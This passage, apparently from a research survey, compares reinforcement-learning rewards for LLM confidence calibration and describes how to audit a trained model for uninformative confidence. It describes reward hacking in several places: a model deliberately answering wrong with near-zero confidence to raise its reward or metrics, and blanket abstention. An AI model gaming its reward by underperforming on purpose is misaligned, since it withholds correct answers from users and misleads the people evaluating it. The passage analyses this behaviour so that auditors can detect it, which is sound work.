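- Before training, the original model attempts each question ten times. If every attempt was wrong, a right answer during training earns an extra $\alpha$. If every attempt was right, a wrong answer loses $\alpha$.

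The third part, the reference-accuracy term, discourages the model from giving up on questions it could already solve. Yang and colleagues used about 106,000 questions in mathematics, science and logic, and the term doesn't apply to the 64% that the original model sometimes got right and sometimes wrong. If the model's chance $p$ of answering one of these correctly is below one half, answering honestly with low confidence gets an average reward of $\beta + p(1-2\beta)$, while a deliberately wrong answer gets $\beta$. The model can therefore hack the reward on these questions by giving up if $\beta$ exceeds 0.5.

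The confidence reward also treats all values on the same side of the threshold alike. An answer with a 60% chance of being correct and one with a 90% chance both earn the highest expected reward at any confidence from 6 to 10, so the reward doesn't encourage the model to rank them correctly. This may help explain why C3RL had the most concentrated confidence reports and the lowest AUROC of the five methods in Wang and colleagues' comparison.

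In Yang and colleagues' tests, the results against RLCR depended on the model. These are averages over their own test set and two general benchmarks:

| Model and reward | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5VL-7B, RLCR | 64.4% | 0.163 | 0.674 |
| Qwen2.5VL-7B, C3RL | 64.5% | 0.107 | 0.696 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, RLCR | 46.7% | 0.112 | 0.709 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, C3RL | 50.1% | 0.159 | 0.691 |

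C3RL improved both confidence measures for Qwen, but for Llama it improved accuracy and worsened both confidence measures. Removing the reference-accuracy term lowered AUROC by 0.019 for Qwen and 0.012 for Llama, so the term helped somewhat to separate right answers from wrong ones.

### Comparing stages within one response

A long response can move from a poor line of reasoning to a good one, or the reverse. Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning*, use these changes in a method called RLCM, short for reinforcement learning with confidence margin. It works as follows:

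1. The training program cuts a response off at several points and makes the model answer from each one several times. The share of right answers shows how promising the reasoning was at that point.
2. A probe of the model's internal activity, similar to the one in TAPS, estimates the chance of success at each point.
3. The program averages the probe's confidence over the points where at least half the answers were right ($B^+$) and over the points where fewer were right ($B^-$). The reward is the difference:

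$$R_{\text{margin}} = \frac{1}{|B^+|}\sum_{b \in B^+} C_b - \frac{1}{|B^-|}\sum_{b \in B^-} C_b.$$

4. The model's total reward is +1 or −1 for its final answer plus $\lambda R_{\text{margin}}$.

If the probe outputs 0.2 and 0.4 at two unpromising points and 0.7 and 0.9 at two promising ones, the margin reward is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. Outputs of 0 and 1 would earn the maximum, so the margin reward alone favours extreme confidence. But the probe is trained separately to fit the measured success rates with a proper scoring rule, and its training doesn't alter the language model. The scoring rule rewards the probe for accurate probabilities, while the language model learns to make good and bad reasoning easier to tell apart.

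The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on mathematics problems. Over five mathematics benchmarks, RLCM had an average ECE of 0.091 and an accuracy of 61.8%, compared with 0.189 and 61.0% for RLCR. Again, much of the difference in ECE came from how they measured confidence. When they measured confidence with a probe, a model trained only on correctness had an ECE of 0.130, and the untrained model had 0.101.

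A comparison using the same probe throughout is more informative:

| Reward for confidence | ECE, AIME 2024 | ECE, AIME 2025 | ECE, OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier penalty on the final answer | 0.224 | 0.317 | 0.200 |
| Brier penalty at intermediate points | 0.064 | 0.171 | 0.100 |
| Margin at intermediate points (RLCM) | 0.061 | 0.120 | 0.068 |

Most of the improvement came from training on intermediate points. Replacing the Brier penalty with the margin helped further on two of the three sets but made little difference on AIME 2024.

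The main tests don't include AUROC, but a voting experiment gives some indirect evidence about discrimination. Choosing the most common of several answers gave RLCM 73.3% accuracy, and weighting each vote by confidence raised this to 74.8%. For RLCR, the same weighting lowered accuracy from 68.3% to 67.5%. RLCM's confidence therefore seems to help identify which of several answers to the same question is right, although its reward never compares different responses.

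### The trade between ranking and probability levels

The main objection to ranking rewards is that they aren't necessarily proper scoring rules and may make the probabilities less accurate. RLSR depends only on the order of the confidences, so it gives the same reward for reports of 0.9 and 0.3 as for 0.95 and 0.85, even though the second pair is overconfident and made a user lose points in the earlier example.

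Calibration and selection are compatible aims. A model that always reported its true chance of being right would be calibrated, and it would also have the lowest expected AURC that its knowledge allowed. Luo and colleagues describe a tension between the two, and write that they agree perfectly only if every right answer gets a confidence of 1 and every wrong one 0. This is true of a perfect ranking, but no model with incomplete knowledge can produce one. The problem is that a ranking reward gives the same score to all sets of confidences with the same order, whether or not they are calibrated.

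The usual reply is that a developer can refit the confidence levels afterwards on held-out answers with correctness labels. One common method, Platt scaling, fits a smooth curve with two adjustable numbers. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) applied it to stated confidence in 22 combinations of model and task. The fitted curve was always increasing, so refitting didn't change the order of the answers by confidence or the sets of answers a user could select with a threshold.

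Isotonic regression is more flexible. It fits the best set of probabilities that never decrease as confidence rises. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) used it on the stated confidence of a model answering PopQA questions, and ECE fell from 0.618 to 0.029. According to the paper, this kind of correction is very hard for a model to learn through reinforcement learning, because long training on a question set is more likely to make it memorise facts. That supports training for the order and fixing the levels separately. (Isotonic regression would have lowered ECE even if the confidence had been uninformative.)

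Refitting can't restore distinctions that training has removed. Suppose RLSR has pushed confidence to 1 for equal numbers of answers with a 60% and a 90% chance of being right. Refitting gives them all a confidence of 0.75, so a user with a threshold of 0.8 rejects every one, including the 90% answers, which are worth using. If a wrong answer loses 4 points, this user gives up an average of 0.25 points per question. Isotonic regression can also create new ties, because it merges neighbouring confidence levels whose accuracies are in the wrong order.

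An increasing correction to confidence scores never reverses the order of two answers, so it can't fix a ranking that puts wrong answers above right ones. Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026) found in *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* that when GPT-4 judged responses, higher estimated confidence did not always mean more agreement with people. This is a particular problem for a common way of choosing a confidence threshold, which starts with the most confident cases and lowers the threshold until it can no longer guarantee the target error rate. A few errors among the most confident cases can stop this process immediately.

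To fix this, they train a separate confidence estimator on pairs of cases, one where the judge agreed with people and one where it didn't. A pair counts as an error unless the case with agreement scores higher by at least a margin $\gamma$. They prove that the rate of wrongly ordered pairs among new cases is at most the error rate on the training pairs plus a term that shrinks as $\gamma$ grows. A larger margin gives a stronger guarantee if the estimator can meet it, but it is harder to meet, so they adjust $\gamma$ during training. The proof covers small networks that score a judge's output, not language models that state their own confidence.

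The refitted levels may also be wrong for new kinds of questions. Luo and colleagues' HotpotQA model had an ECE of 0.11 on school mathematics and 0.50 on SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, so a correction fitted to one set would probably not suit the other. Refitting on held-out labels from a faulty grader reproduces the grader's errors, and refitting on few labels is imprecise. With 25 labelled answers at a confidence level where the true accuracy is 80%, the measured accuracy has a standard error of 8 percentage points.

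Finally, refitting helps only if software replaces the model's number before anyone uses it. When people read the model's own text, RLCR's better-calibrated confidence levels may be more useful than RLSR's better ranking. If a developer controls the displayed number and has enough reliable labels from the intended use, the better ranking is more useful.

| Reward | What it compares | What it preserves | Main risks |
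|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | Each confidence with its own correctness label | Probability levels, since the true chance is the best report | Much of the gain can come from learning the base rate |
| RLSR | All answers in a batch | The order of answers across different questions | Answers above 50% may collect at the top; levels need refitting |
| ORCE | Responses with different estimated chances of being right | Differences between likely and very likely answers | Noisy estimates put answers in the wrong order; order alone doesn't fix the levels |
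| CSR | The meanings of several answers to one question | A link between agreement and correctness | It needs several samples in use and can discourage a lone right answer |
| C3RL | Confidence with a fixed threshold, and answers with earlier results | Accuracy on questions the model could already solve | It gives no reward for distinctions on the same side of the threshold |
| RLCM | Stages within one response | The difference between promising and unpromising reasoning, with levels from a separately trained probe | It needs access to the model's internal activity and doesn't directly compare different answers |

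## Testing a trained model for uninformative confidence

An audit needs several measurements, because uninformative confidence can score well on almost any single one. The auditor starts with answers to questions not used in training and splits them into one half for fitting baselines and corrections and another for scoring. It also helps to sample about ten answers to each of a few hundred questions. People should check a sample of the correctness labels beforehand, since a faulty grader distorts every later result.

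### Clean the data and check accuracy

Software that extracts confidence from a model's text may record a default value when it finds no number. Cacioli (2026), in *Screen Before You Interpret*, found that a parser had done this with GPT-oss-120B's responses, recording 50 each time. These defaults made up 980 of the 1,500 values. An earlier version of the study contained a worse error. DeepSeek-R1 had declined to answer 71 of 72 free-text questions, but the test software recorded the declines as confident answers and the grader marked them wrong. This made R1 seem more confident when it was wrong, with a correlation of −0.80 between confidence and correctness. Without those questions, the correlation was 0.03.

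*Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026), which tests RLCR among other methods, calculates accuracy over all responses but confidence scores only over responses with a valid confidence number. An auditor who does this should also report how many responses had no valid number. If the model mostly omits its confidence on hard questions, the scores will look too good.

The next check is whether confidence training lowered accuracy, because deliberately wrong answers given with 0% confidence can make every confidence metric look better. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right and always reports 80% confidence. Training then teaches it to answer 50 of the questions wrong with 0% confidence, and it gets 40 of the other 50 right at 80% confidence. ECE stays at zero and AUROC rises from 0.5 to 0.92, but the model gets half as many questions right. If the model can abstain, the auditor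 should also compare it with the earlier model at matched coverage.

### Count the confidence values

A list of the values the model uses, with separate counts for right and wrong answers, often reveals uninformative confidence before any further calculation. Ties put a ceiling on AUROC. If one value accounts for a share $u$ of the right answers and a share $v$ of the wrong ones, then a share $uv$ of all right–wrong pairs are ties, and

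$$\text{AUROC} \le 1 - \tfrac12 uv.$$

A model that reports 95% confidence for four fifths of both its right and its wrong answers can't have an AUROC above 0.68.

In data that Cacioli reanalysed, Qwen1.5-7B-chat used at most six different confidence values on any of ten benchmarks, and its AUROC averaged 0.501. Gemma 3 1B reported a confidence of exactly 100 for 96% of its answers to another set of questions and had an AUROC of 0.498.

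But confidence can still be informative when a model reports one value most of the time. A model that is right 95% of the time should rarely report low confidence. In another of Cacioli's tests, 20 models chose whether to keep or withdraw each answer. Eight made the same choice at least 95% of the time, yet five of those eight withdrew wrong answers significantly more often than right ones.

The auditor needs enough wrong answers to tell these cases apart. Cacioli classifies a model as confident almost regardless of correctness only if the 95% interval for the share of errors with high confidence lies above 90%. Meeting that threshold takes 35 errors if all of them had high confidence and 139 if 95% of them did. A model that is right 95% of the time has to answer about 700 questions to make 35 errors.

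The result also depends on the threshold for high confidence. The median model in one of Cacioli's datasets gave a confidence of 90 or more for 91% of its answers. Of the 33 models, 24 failed the test with a threshold of 50, but 28 or 29 passed with thresholds between 90 and 95. The auditor should therefore choose the threshold in advance, preferably the one the finished system will use.

### Compare with a constant

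The simplest baseline reports the same confidence for every answer. The auditor sets it to the accuracy on the fitting half and calculates its Brier score on the scoring half. The model's skill is its proportional improvement on that score:

$$\text{skill} = 1 - \frac{\text{Brier}_{\text{model}}}{\text{Brier}_{\text{constant}}}.$$

A score of 0 means the model does no better than the constant, and 1 is perfect. Hamill and Juras note in *Measuring forecast skill* (2006) that the constant should ideally come from independent data, although forecasters often take it from the test sample. If the fitted constant is $\hat b$ and the base rate in the scoring half is $b$, the constant's Brier score is $b(1-b) + (\hat b - b)^2$. With 1,000 fitting answers and similar questions in both halves, the second term is usually around 0.0002. It becomes important when the scoring questions are harder than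 the fitting questions.

Skill can be at or below zero even when the model's confidence carries useful information, because miscalibration can outweigh it, so the auditor should also report reliability and resolution. If resolution looks useful, refitting the confidence levels on the first half of the data should raise skill on the second half.

Resolution is rarely exactly zero in a finite sample, even for random confidence. If random values fall into $K$ bins and there are $N$ answers, the expected resolution is about

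$$\frac{K-1}{N}\,b(1-b).$$

With ten bins and a base rate of 60%, the resolution expected by chance is 0.022 for 100 answers and 0.001 for 2,000. An auditor can also estimate it by shuffling the correctness labels many times and recalculating resolution each time.

### Calculate AUROC within each dataset

Most audits combine several datasets, and a model can get a high AUROC by recognizing which dataset a question comes from. Suppose a test contains 1,000 school arithmetic problems and 1,000 obscure trivia questions. The model gets 900 of the arithmetic problems right and reports a confidence of 0.9 on all 1,000. It gets 200 of the trivia questions right and reports 0.2 on all 1,000.

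| | Arithmetic | Trivia | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 900 of 1,000 | 200 of 1,000 | 1,100 of 2,000 |
| Stated confidence | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 or 0.2 |
| ECE | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.854 |
| Skill over the base rate in that column | 0 | 0 | 49% |

Together, the datasets contain 1,100 × 900 = 990,000 right–wrong pairs. In 720,000 of them, the right answer is to an arithmetic problem and the wrong one is to a trivia question, so the model ranks them correctly. It ranks 20,000 pairs in the wrong order and gives both answers the same confidence in the other 250,000. Ties count as half, so AUROC is (720,000 + 125,000) / 990,000 = 0.854, even though the model's confidence doesn't help anyone choose among the trivia answers.

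Hamill and Juras showed the same effect with two imaginary islands whose weather nobody can predict. The forecasts were random draws from each island's usual temperatures. When they pooled the islands, both the Brier skill score and a score based on AUROC were positive, and both rose as the difference between the islands' climates increased.

Pooling can also exaggerate a real ability. In a simulation in *Problems and shortcuts in deep learning for screening mammography* (2023), the AUROC was 0.7 on each of two datasets but 0.85 on the two combined, because one dataset had more positive cases and higher scores overall. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) warns that one method can even have a better pooled AUROC than another but a worse one within each group of questions.

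The remedy is to calculate AUROC within each dataset and average the results, and to measure skill against each dataset's own base rate. The pooled figure is still relevant if real users send the same mixture of questions, though a developer could get the benefit more easily by looking up the accuracy for each type of question. As a rough guide, Yona and colleagues found that published AUROCs for realistic factual questions mostly fall between 0.70 and 0.85. A much higher pooled figure is a reason to check whether the test mixes easy and hard datasets.

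### Calculate AUROC within each question

The same problem can occur inside a single dataset, where some questions are harder than others. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, divides the right–wrong pairs into those that share a question and those that don't. If a share $\lambda$ of pairs come from the same question, then

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{pooled}} = \lambda\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{within}} + (1-\lambda)\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{between}}.$$

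A score that depends only on the question is the same for every answer to that question, so its within-question AUROC is exactly 0.5. If the test has one answer per question, $\lambda$ is zero, and a high AUROC can't show that the score reflects anything more than question difficulty.

$\lambda$ is usually tiny even with several answers per question. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) studied AI agents that attempted the same tasks repeatedly. In more than 99.93% of the pairs, the two attempts came from different tasks or different models. A score based only on how often each model failed each task reached a pooled AUROC of 0.945, even though its AUROC within a task was 0.5.

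Bulut reconstructed a published probe that predicts from the first few words of a response whether the answer will be right. Its AUROC was 0.849 pooled across problems but 0.496 within problems. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, measured certainty from the probabilities that models assign to their next words. One such measure had an average AUROC of 0.799 when they pooled the questions, but 0.583 when they compared answers to the same question. These studies did not test stated confidence, but pooled and within-question AUROC can differ in this way for any score.

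A low within-question AUROC is a problem only for some uses. A product that gives one answer to each question and sends doubtful questions to a person mainly needs to recognize hard questions. Choosing the best of several answers, or stopping an agent whose current attempt is going badly, requires telling good attempts from bad ones on the same question. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that stopping attempts early became worthwhile only when the within-task AUROC reached roughly 0.84 to 0.93. Monitors that judged an attempt early on had a within-task AUROC between 0.50 and 0.55.

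To calculate the within-question figure, the auditor keeps the questions with at least one right and one wrong answer, calculates AUROC for each and averages the results. If a model gets a question right 90% of the time, four attempts will include both outcomes in only 34% of cases, and ten attempts in 65%. The figure also depends on how the average is weighted. In Zhou and colleagues' data, the same measure was 0.615 with every question weighted equally and 0.583 with every pair of right and wrong answers weighted equally.

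### Add a classifier that sees only the question

Another baseline predicts from the question alone whether the model will answer correctly. The auditor trains it on questions and correctness labels from the fitting half, then calculates its AUROC on the scoring half.

The baseline can be very simple. Bulut used the problem's topic and official difficulty level, the name of the model, and counts of characters, words, numbers, operators and equations. *No Answer Needed* (2025) converts each question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and fits a standard classifier to these lists. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) trains a language model to predict, with a yes or no, whether a named model will answer a question correctly. Such baselines can be strong. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues cite one that predicted agents' success on software tasks from the problem statement alone,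 with an AUROC of 0.786.

If this classifier does as well as the model's stated confidence, the confidence may reflect only visible features of the question, such as its topic or length. A more direct test is to fit one predictor using the classifier's score alone and another using that score plus the stated confidence, then compare them on the scoring half. Bulut tested early signals from inside a model this way. Question features alone gave an AUROC of 0.83 and adding the signals gave 0.85, but the 95% interval for the difference ran from −0.054 to 0.167. The result is consistent with either no benefit from the signals or a moderate one.

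Stated confidence that adds no information beyond the classifier's predictions can still help a user who has no classifier. But a developer could get the same information from the classifier, without confidence training.

### Three confidence signals on the same questions

Part of this audit appears in Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*. They tested five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on factual questions and mathematics, and compared three signals:

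- For verbal confidence, the model chose one of five labels, from "certain" to "no idea", which the researchers converted to probabilities.
- An internal probe read the model's activity before it answered and predicted whether its sampled answers would disagree.
- Sampling agreement measured how far ten answers to the same question agreed.

Over all the test questions, the three signals had nearly equal ECEs, between 0.036 and 0.043. But each signal was available for a different set of questions, so the researchers also compared them on the 842 questions that had all three. The models got 28.15% of these right, so always reporting that figure would give a Brier score of 0.2815 × 0.7185 = 0.2023. The last column compares each signal with this constant forecast.

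| Signal | ECE, 15 bins | ECE, 10 bins | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal confidence | 0.0366 | 0.0326 | 0.0017 | 0.0316 | 0.1713 | 15% |
| Internal probe | 0.0500 | 0.0338 | 0.0022 | 0.0515 | 0.1524 | 25% |
| Sampling agreement | 0.0704 | 0.0680 | 0.0081 | 0.0637 | 0.1465 | 28% |

A developer who chose by ECE would pick verbal confidence, which has half the resolution of sampling agreement and the worst Brier score. Compared with verbal confidence, sampling agreement's poorer calibration adds 0.006 to its Brier score, but its better resolution subtracts 0.032. Sampling agreement takes about ten times as much compute.

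The number of bins also affects the comparison. With 10 bins, the probe's ECE is almost the same as that of verbal confidence, but with 15 it is more than a third higher. An auditor should fix the number of bins in advance and also report results for at least one other number.

Even the 15% skill may overstate what verbal confidence contributed. The 842 questions came from ten combinations of model and dataset, and the researchers adjusted each signal separately for each combination before scoring it. After this adjustment, an uninformative signal would equal the combination's base rate on every question. If the base rates had a standard deviation of 18 percentage points, that variation alone would produce a resolution of 0.0316, the same as verbal confidence. A spread that large is plausible, since accuracy ranged from 13% to 59% across just five of the study's mathematics combinations.

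The correlations between signals support the same conclusion. The correlation between verbal confidence and the probe rose from 0.09 before the adjustment to 0.83 after it. Ghosh and colleagues attribute the higher figure mostly to differences in difficulty between the combinations. Comparing each signal with a separate constant for every combination would remove this effect. The difference between verbal confidence and agreement is more trustworthy than either skill figure, because both signals received the same adjustment.

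They also tested whether the way they asked for confidence mattered. Besides the five labels, they asked for a number from 0 to 100, and in a third format they let the model answer or pass, with 1 point for a right answer, −2 for a wrong one and 0 for passing. They had set a rank correlation of at least 0.60 as the standard for agreement between formats:

| Formats compared | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
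| Number and label | 0.126 |
| Number and answer-or-pass | −0.069 |
| Label and answer-or-pass | 0.247 |

Of the 15,000 confidence numbers, 13,121 were 90 or higher, and this narrow range probably lowered the correlations. But the models' responses were also inconsistent. Under the scoring rule, a model should answer whenever its chance of being right is above two thirds, yet the models passed on 26.8% of the questions for which they had stated 90% or more.

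Cacioli found a similar problem across 20 models. Two measures were almost unrelated (rank correlation −0.07): how well a model's decisions to keep or withdraw answers tracked correctness, and the AUROC of its numerical confidence on a different set of questions. An audit result therefore applies only to the format tested, so auditors should test the format that users will see.

Ghosh and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on the words in each question. For 9 of 11 combinations with factual questions, it predicted disagreement among the sampled answers at least as well as the probe at the earliest layer where the probe worked. Probes at later layers did better. An audit of stated confidence needs a question-only baseline that predicts correctness, but this classifier predicted disagreement.

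None of the models had been trained with a confidence reward, and all came from one family of small models. The study therefore shows how an audit can overturn a ranking based on ECE, but it can't show how RLCR or any other reward affects confidence.

### Calculate intervals and try harder questions

Answers to the same question are not independent, so an ordinary confidence interval would be too narrow. Zhou and colleagues instead use a bootstrap over questions. They draw questions at random with replacement, keep all the answers to each question together, and recalculate the score. They repeat this thousands of times and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval. To compare two signals, they score both on the same draws and find an interval for the difference.

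Wrong answers are often scarce, which makes AUROC estimates imprecise. If a model gets 940 of 1,000 questions right and its confidence is random, AUROC has a standard error of about 0.038, so an AUROC of 0.57 could be due to chance. When Cacioli repeated the keep-or-withdraw analysis on random halves of the 452 questions, only 6 of the 20 models got the same verdict at least 90% of the time.

Treating repeated training runs as independent can also overstate the evidence for an improvement. Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded or Guessing?*, trained confidence probes for five vision-language models with five random seeds each. When they treated the 25 results as independent, adding a Brier penalty significantly improved the Brier score (p = 0.019). The improvement was no longer significant when they resampled whole models and corrected for multiple tests.

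They trained their probes on one set of questions about images and also tested them on six others, including sets about medical images and financial charts. An audit of stated confidence needs a similar test on harder, unfamiliar questions, keeping the constant and any refitted levels from the original data. If AUROC within the new dataset stays about the same while ECE rises, as happened with Damani and colleagues' model, the confidence is still informative but its levels need refitting. If average confidence barely changes while accuracy falls sharply, the model may have learned the base rate of its training questions. An AUROC near 0.5 on the new questions suggests that confidence depended on cues specific to the original questions.

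### Choose a checkpoint

Training produces a series of checkpoints, or saved copies of the model, and choosing the one with the lowest ECE favours uninformative confidence. Khanmohammadi and colleagues choose by a combined score:

$$0.6 \times \text{AUROC} + 0.4 \times (1 - \text{ECE}).$$

In DCPO's results on DROP, ECE and the Brier score both favoured the less informative model, but the combined score favours the more informative one. Without CalibSFT, the model has an AUROC of 0.593 and an ECE of 0.023, which give a combined score of 0.747. With CalibSFT, it has an AUROC of 0.759 and an ECE of 0.136, which give 0.801.

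Khanmohammadi and colleagues chose these weights partly to discourage confidence from collapsing onto a narrow range, but the weights don't prevent this. A model that always reports the same confidence, perfectly calibrated, scores 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.70, while an informative model with an AUROC of 0.65 and an ECE of 0.25 scores 0.69. A model beats the constant only if its AUROC exceeds 0.5 by more than two thirds of its ECE. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026) uses the same kind of score but also requires the chosen model to predict better than chance, which excludes the constant.

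A developer who uses this method should also set a minimum accuracy, since a model that gives up on questions can score very well. The developer should calculate AUROC within each dataset and average the results, or the score will be higher for models that recognize which dataset a question came from. If software will refit the model's confidence before anyone sees it, the developer should refit each checkpoint's confidence before calculating ECE. The final audit should use questions that were not used to choose the checkpoint, because the best of many checkpoints will look better than it is on the data used to select it.

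### Match the results to likely causes

| Pattern of results | Likely cause | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| ECE near zero, AUROC near 0.5, one value close to the base rate | Base-rate reporting | Change the reward or the training data, since refitting can't help |
| Nearly all values high, for right and wrong answers alike | Confidence was saturated before training and training rarely sampled lower values | Teach a wider range first, as CalibSFT does |
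| Average confidence fell but AUROC didn't improve | Uniform hedging | Compare resolution before and after training |
| Low ECE on the grader's labels, but confidence well below accuracy on human labels | The grader rejects right answers | Repair the grader, or correct for its error rates |
| Pooled AUROC high, AUROC near 0.5 within each dataset | The model recognizes the dataset | Measure skill against each dataset's own base rate |
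| AUROC good within datasets but near 0.5 within questions | The model recognizes hard questions but not its own errors on them | Use confidence to pass questions on, not to choose among answers |
| A question-only classifier does as well, and confidence adds nothing to it | Confidence reflects visible features of the question | Consider using the classifier instead |
| AUROC good, ECE high, Brier score worse than the constant's | The ranking is useful but the levels are wrong | Refit on separate labelled answers |
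| AUROC and ECE both improved, but accuracy fell and many wrong answers have confidence near zero | Abandoned answers | Check whether a deliberately wrong answer with near-zero confidence can earn more than an honest attempt |
| Few wrong answers and very low coverage | Blanket abstention | Make the model answer, then measure how often it is right |
| Good results in one format and poor results in another | Confidence depends on the prompt | Repeat the audit in the format that users will see |
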